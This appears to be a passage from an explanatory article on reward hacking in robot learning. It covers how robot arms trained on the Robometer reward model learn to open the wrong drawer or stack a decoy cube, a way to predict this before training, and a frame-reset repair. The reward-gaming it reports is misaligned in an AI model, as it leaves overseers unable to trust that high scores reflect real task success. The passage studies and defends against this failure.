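Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of training, in which the robot seeks more reward without moving too far from its starting policy. If the starting policy $\pi_0$ produces an attempt $\tau$ with reward $r(\tau)$, the best compromise changes the probability of that attempt to

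$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further. High-scoring attempts become more common and low-scoring ones less common, whether or not they succeed.

The drawer results show how this works. For illustration, suppose every attempt receives the average Robometer score for its outcome, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after training |
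|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Successes have the highest average score, but wrong-drawer openings also score well above the overall average of 0.32, so they become much more common. When training makes only small changes, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace.

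The model is only approximate for these policies, because real training can also create new behaviour. It used the actual scores of individual attempts to predict that wrong-drawer openings would rise by 7.2 points. They rose by an average of 10.2 points across eight Robometer runs.

A stacking task was a stronger test because the researchers made their predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly competed with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The rule therefore predicted that decoy stacks would increase when a similar red decoy was in that position.

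Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in one arrangement. In the other two, where the rule predicted no increase, they fell from 18% to zero. One of these two swapped the target and the decoy. The simulator's binary success signal eliminated decoy stacks in all three arrangements.

Developers can use this to run a check before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, score the attempts with the reward model, and compare the average scores. The researchers' predictions from this check were correct in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check would also have worked on real video, where Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials.

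The check works only if someone has identified the suspicious outcome to count and the starting policy occasionally produces it, which limits its use against reward hacking in general. Developers who had never imagined an arm moving a table would not have known to count that outcome.

Stronger optimisation can do more damage. In a simpler experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered a frozen policy. In one run, the starting policy succeeded in 12 of 64 attempts. Training on true completion raised this to 54. Training on Robometer lowered it to 4, and the arm opened the wrong drawer in 54 of the 64 attempts. By that point, the problem would have been visible in a plot of the success rate.

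### Putting the other drawers back

The repair in *CRITICHACK* changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the program takes the stored state behind each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and redraws the frame. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed.

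This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. After training on the repaired reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

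Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the arm's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the arm had nudged another drawer at least that far. A constraint on side effects therefore needs the same careful tuning as a term in a dense cost.

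The repair requires a simulator that tracks the position of every object. Such a simulator can usually also check whether the right drawer is open, so the designer could use true completion instead of Robometer. The repair is most useful when she has many tasks and does not want to write a goal test for each. It also fixes only failures that involve moving the wrong thing. A hand that hides an object from the camera may move nothing else, so the redrawn frames would be misleading in the same way.

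A more general solution is to train reward models on better examples of failure. Luo and colleagues recommend using attempts in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Real examples of mistakes are scarce, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. They released 3,156 recordings of real robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects. The labelled errors cover only about 1.3% of the frames. These recordings can help a model recognise setbacks, but they all end in success, so none ends with the wrong task completed.

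### Measured success and estimated success

The drawer experiment separates two ways a completion signal can fail. The goal test may not describe what the designer wants, or the reward may misreport the result of that test. The simulator's drawer reading is exact, so the only remaining failures are things the test doesn't check, such as whether the robot moved the table or knocked over a glass. Robometer's score can fail in both ways, and training makes its errors more frequent when they earn high scores.

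A physical robot can sometimes measure success almost directly. If a phone shows that it is charging, that is good evidence that the charger is in the socket, but someone or something still has to look at a folded shirt. Inspecting the shirt by hand gives better evidence than watching a video, as the apparent grasp showed. The quality of the evidence matters more than how many values the signal can take. The true drawer signal was graded and worked well, while a yes-or-no verdict from Robometer would have accepted most of the wrong-drawer openings.

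On present evidence, rewarding only completion does not eliminate reward hacking. It removes the errors that come from rewarding progress but leaves those in the goal test, the rule for ending episodes and the judge. How much safer this makes a robot is unknown. *CRITICHACK* covers two simulated tasks and one real one, in scenes with a tempting wrong object. Its only hand-written dense reward credited the arm for each increase in the middle drawer's opening. Three runs with this reward raised success by 13.3 points without a measurable change in wrong-drawer openings. But the reward measured only the task's own goal and had none of the extra terms, such as rewards for reaching or grasping, that caused problems in other projects.

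A broader comparison would include a dense cost with such terms. It would train the same starting policies for several different amounts of time on each of four rewards: exact completion, a fixed reward model, a classifier that keeps learning from the robot's attempts, and this dense cost after careful tuning. People who did not know which reward a robot had received would then examine its highest-scoring attempts and describe anything unacceptable in their own words, since a fixed list of faults could miss unexpected ones like the moved table. If faults increased with training as quickly under exact completion as under the dense cost, completion signals would be no safer. If they increased only when a model judged success, engineers would do better to improve how the model judges than to return to dense costs.
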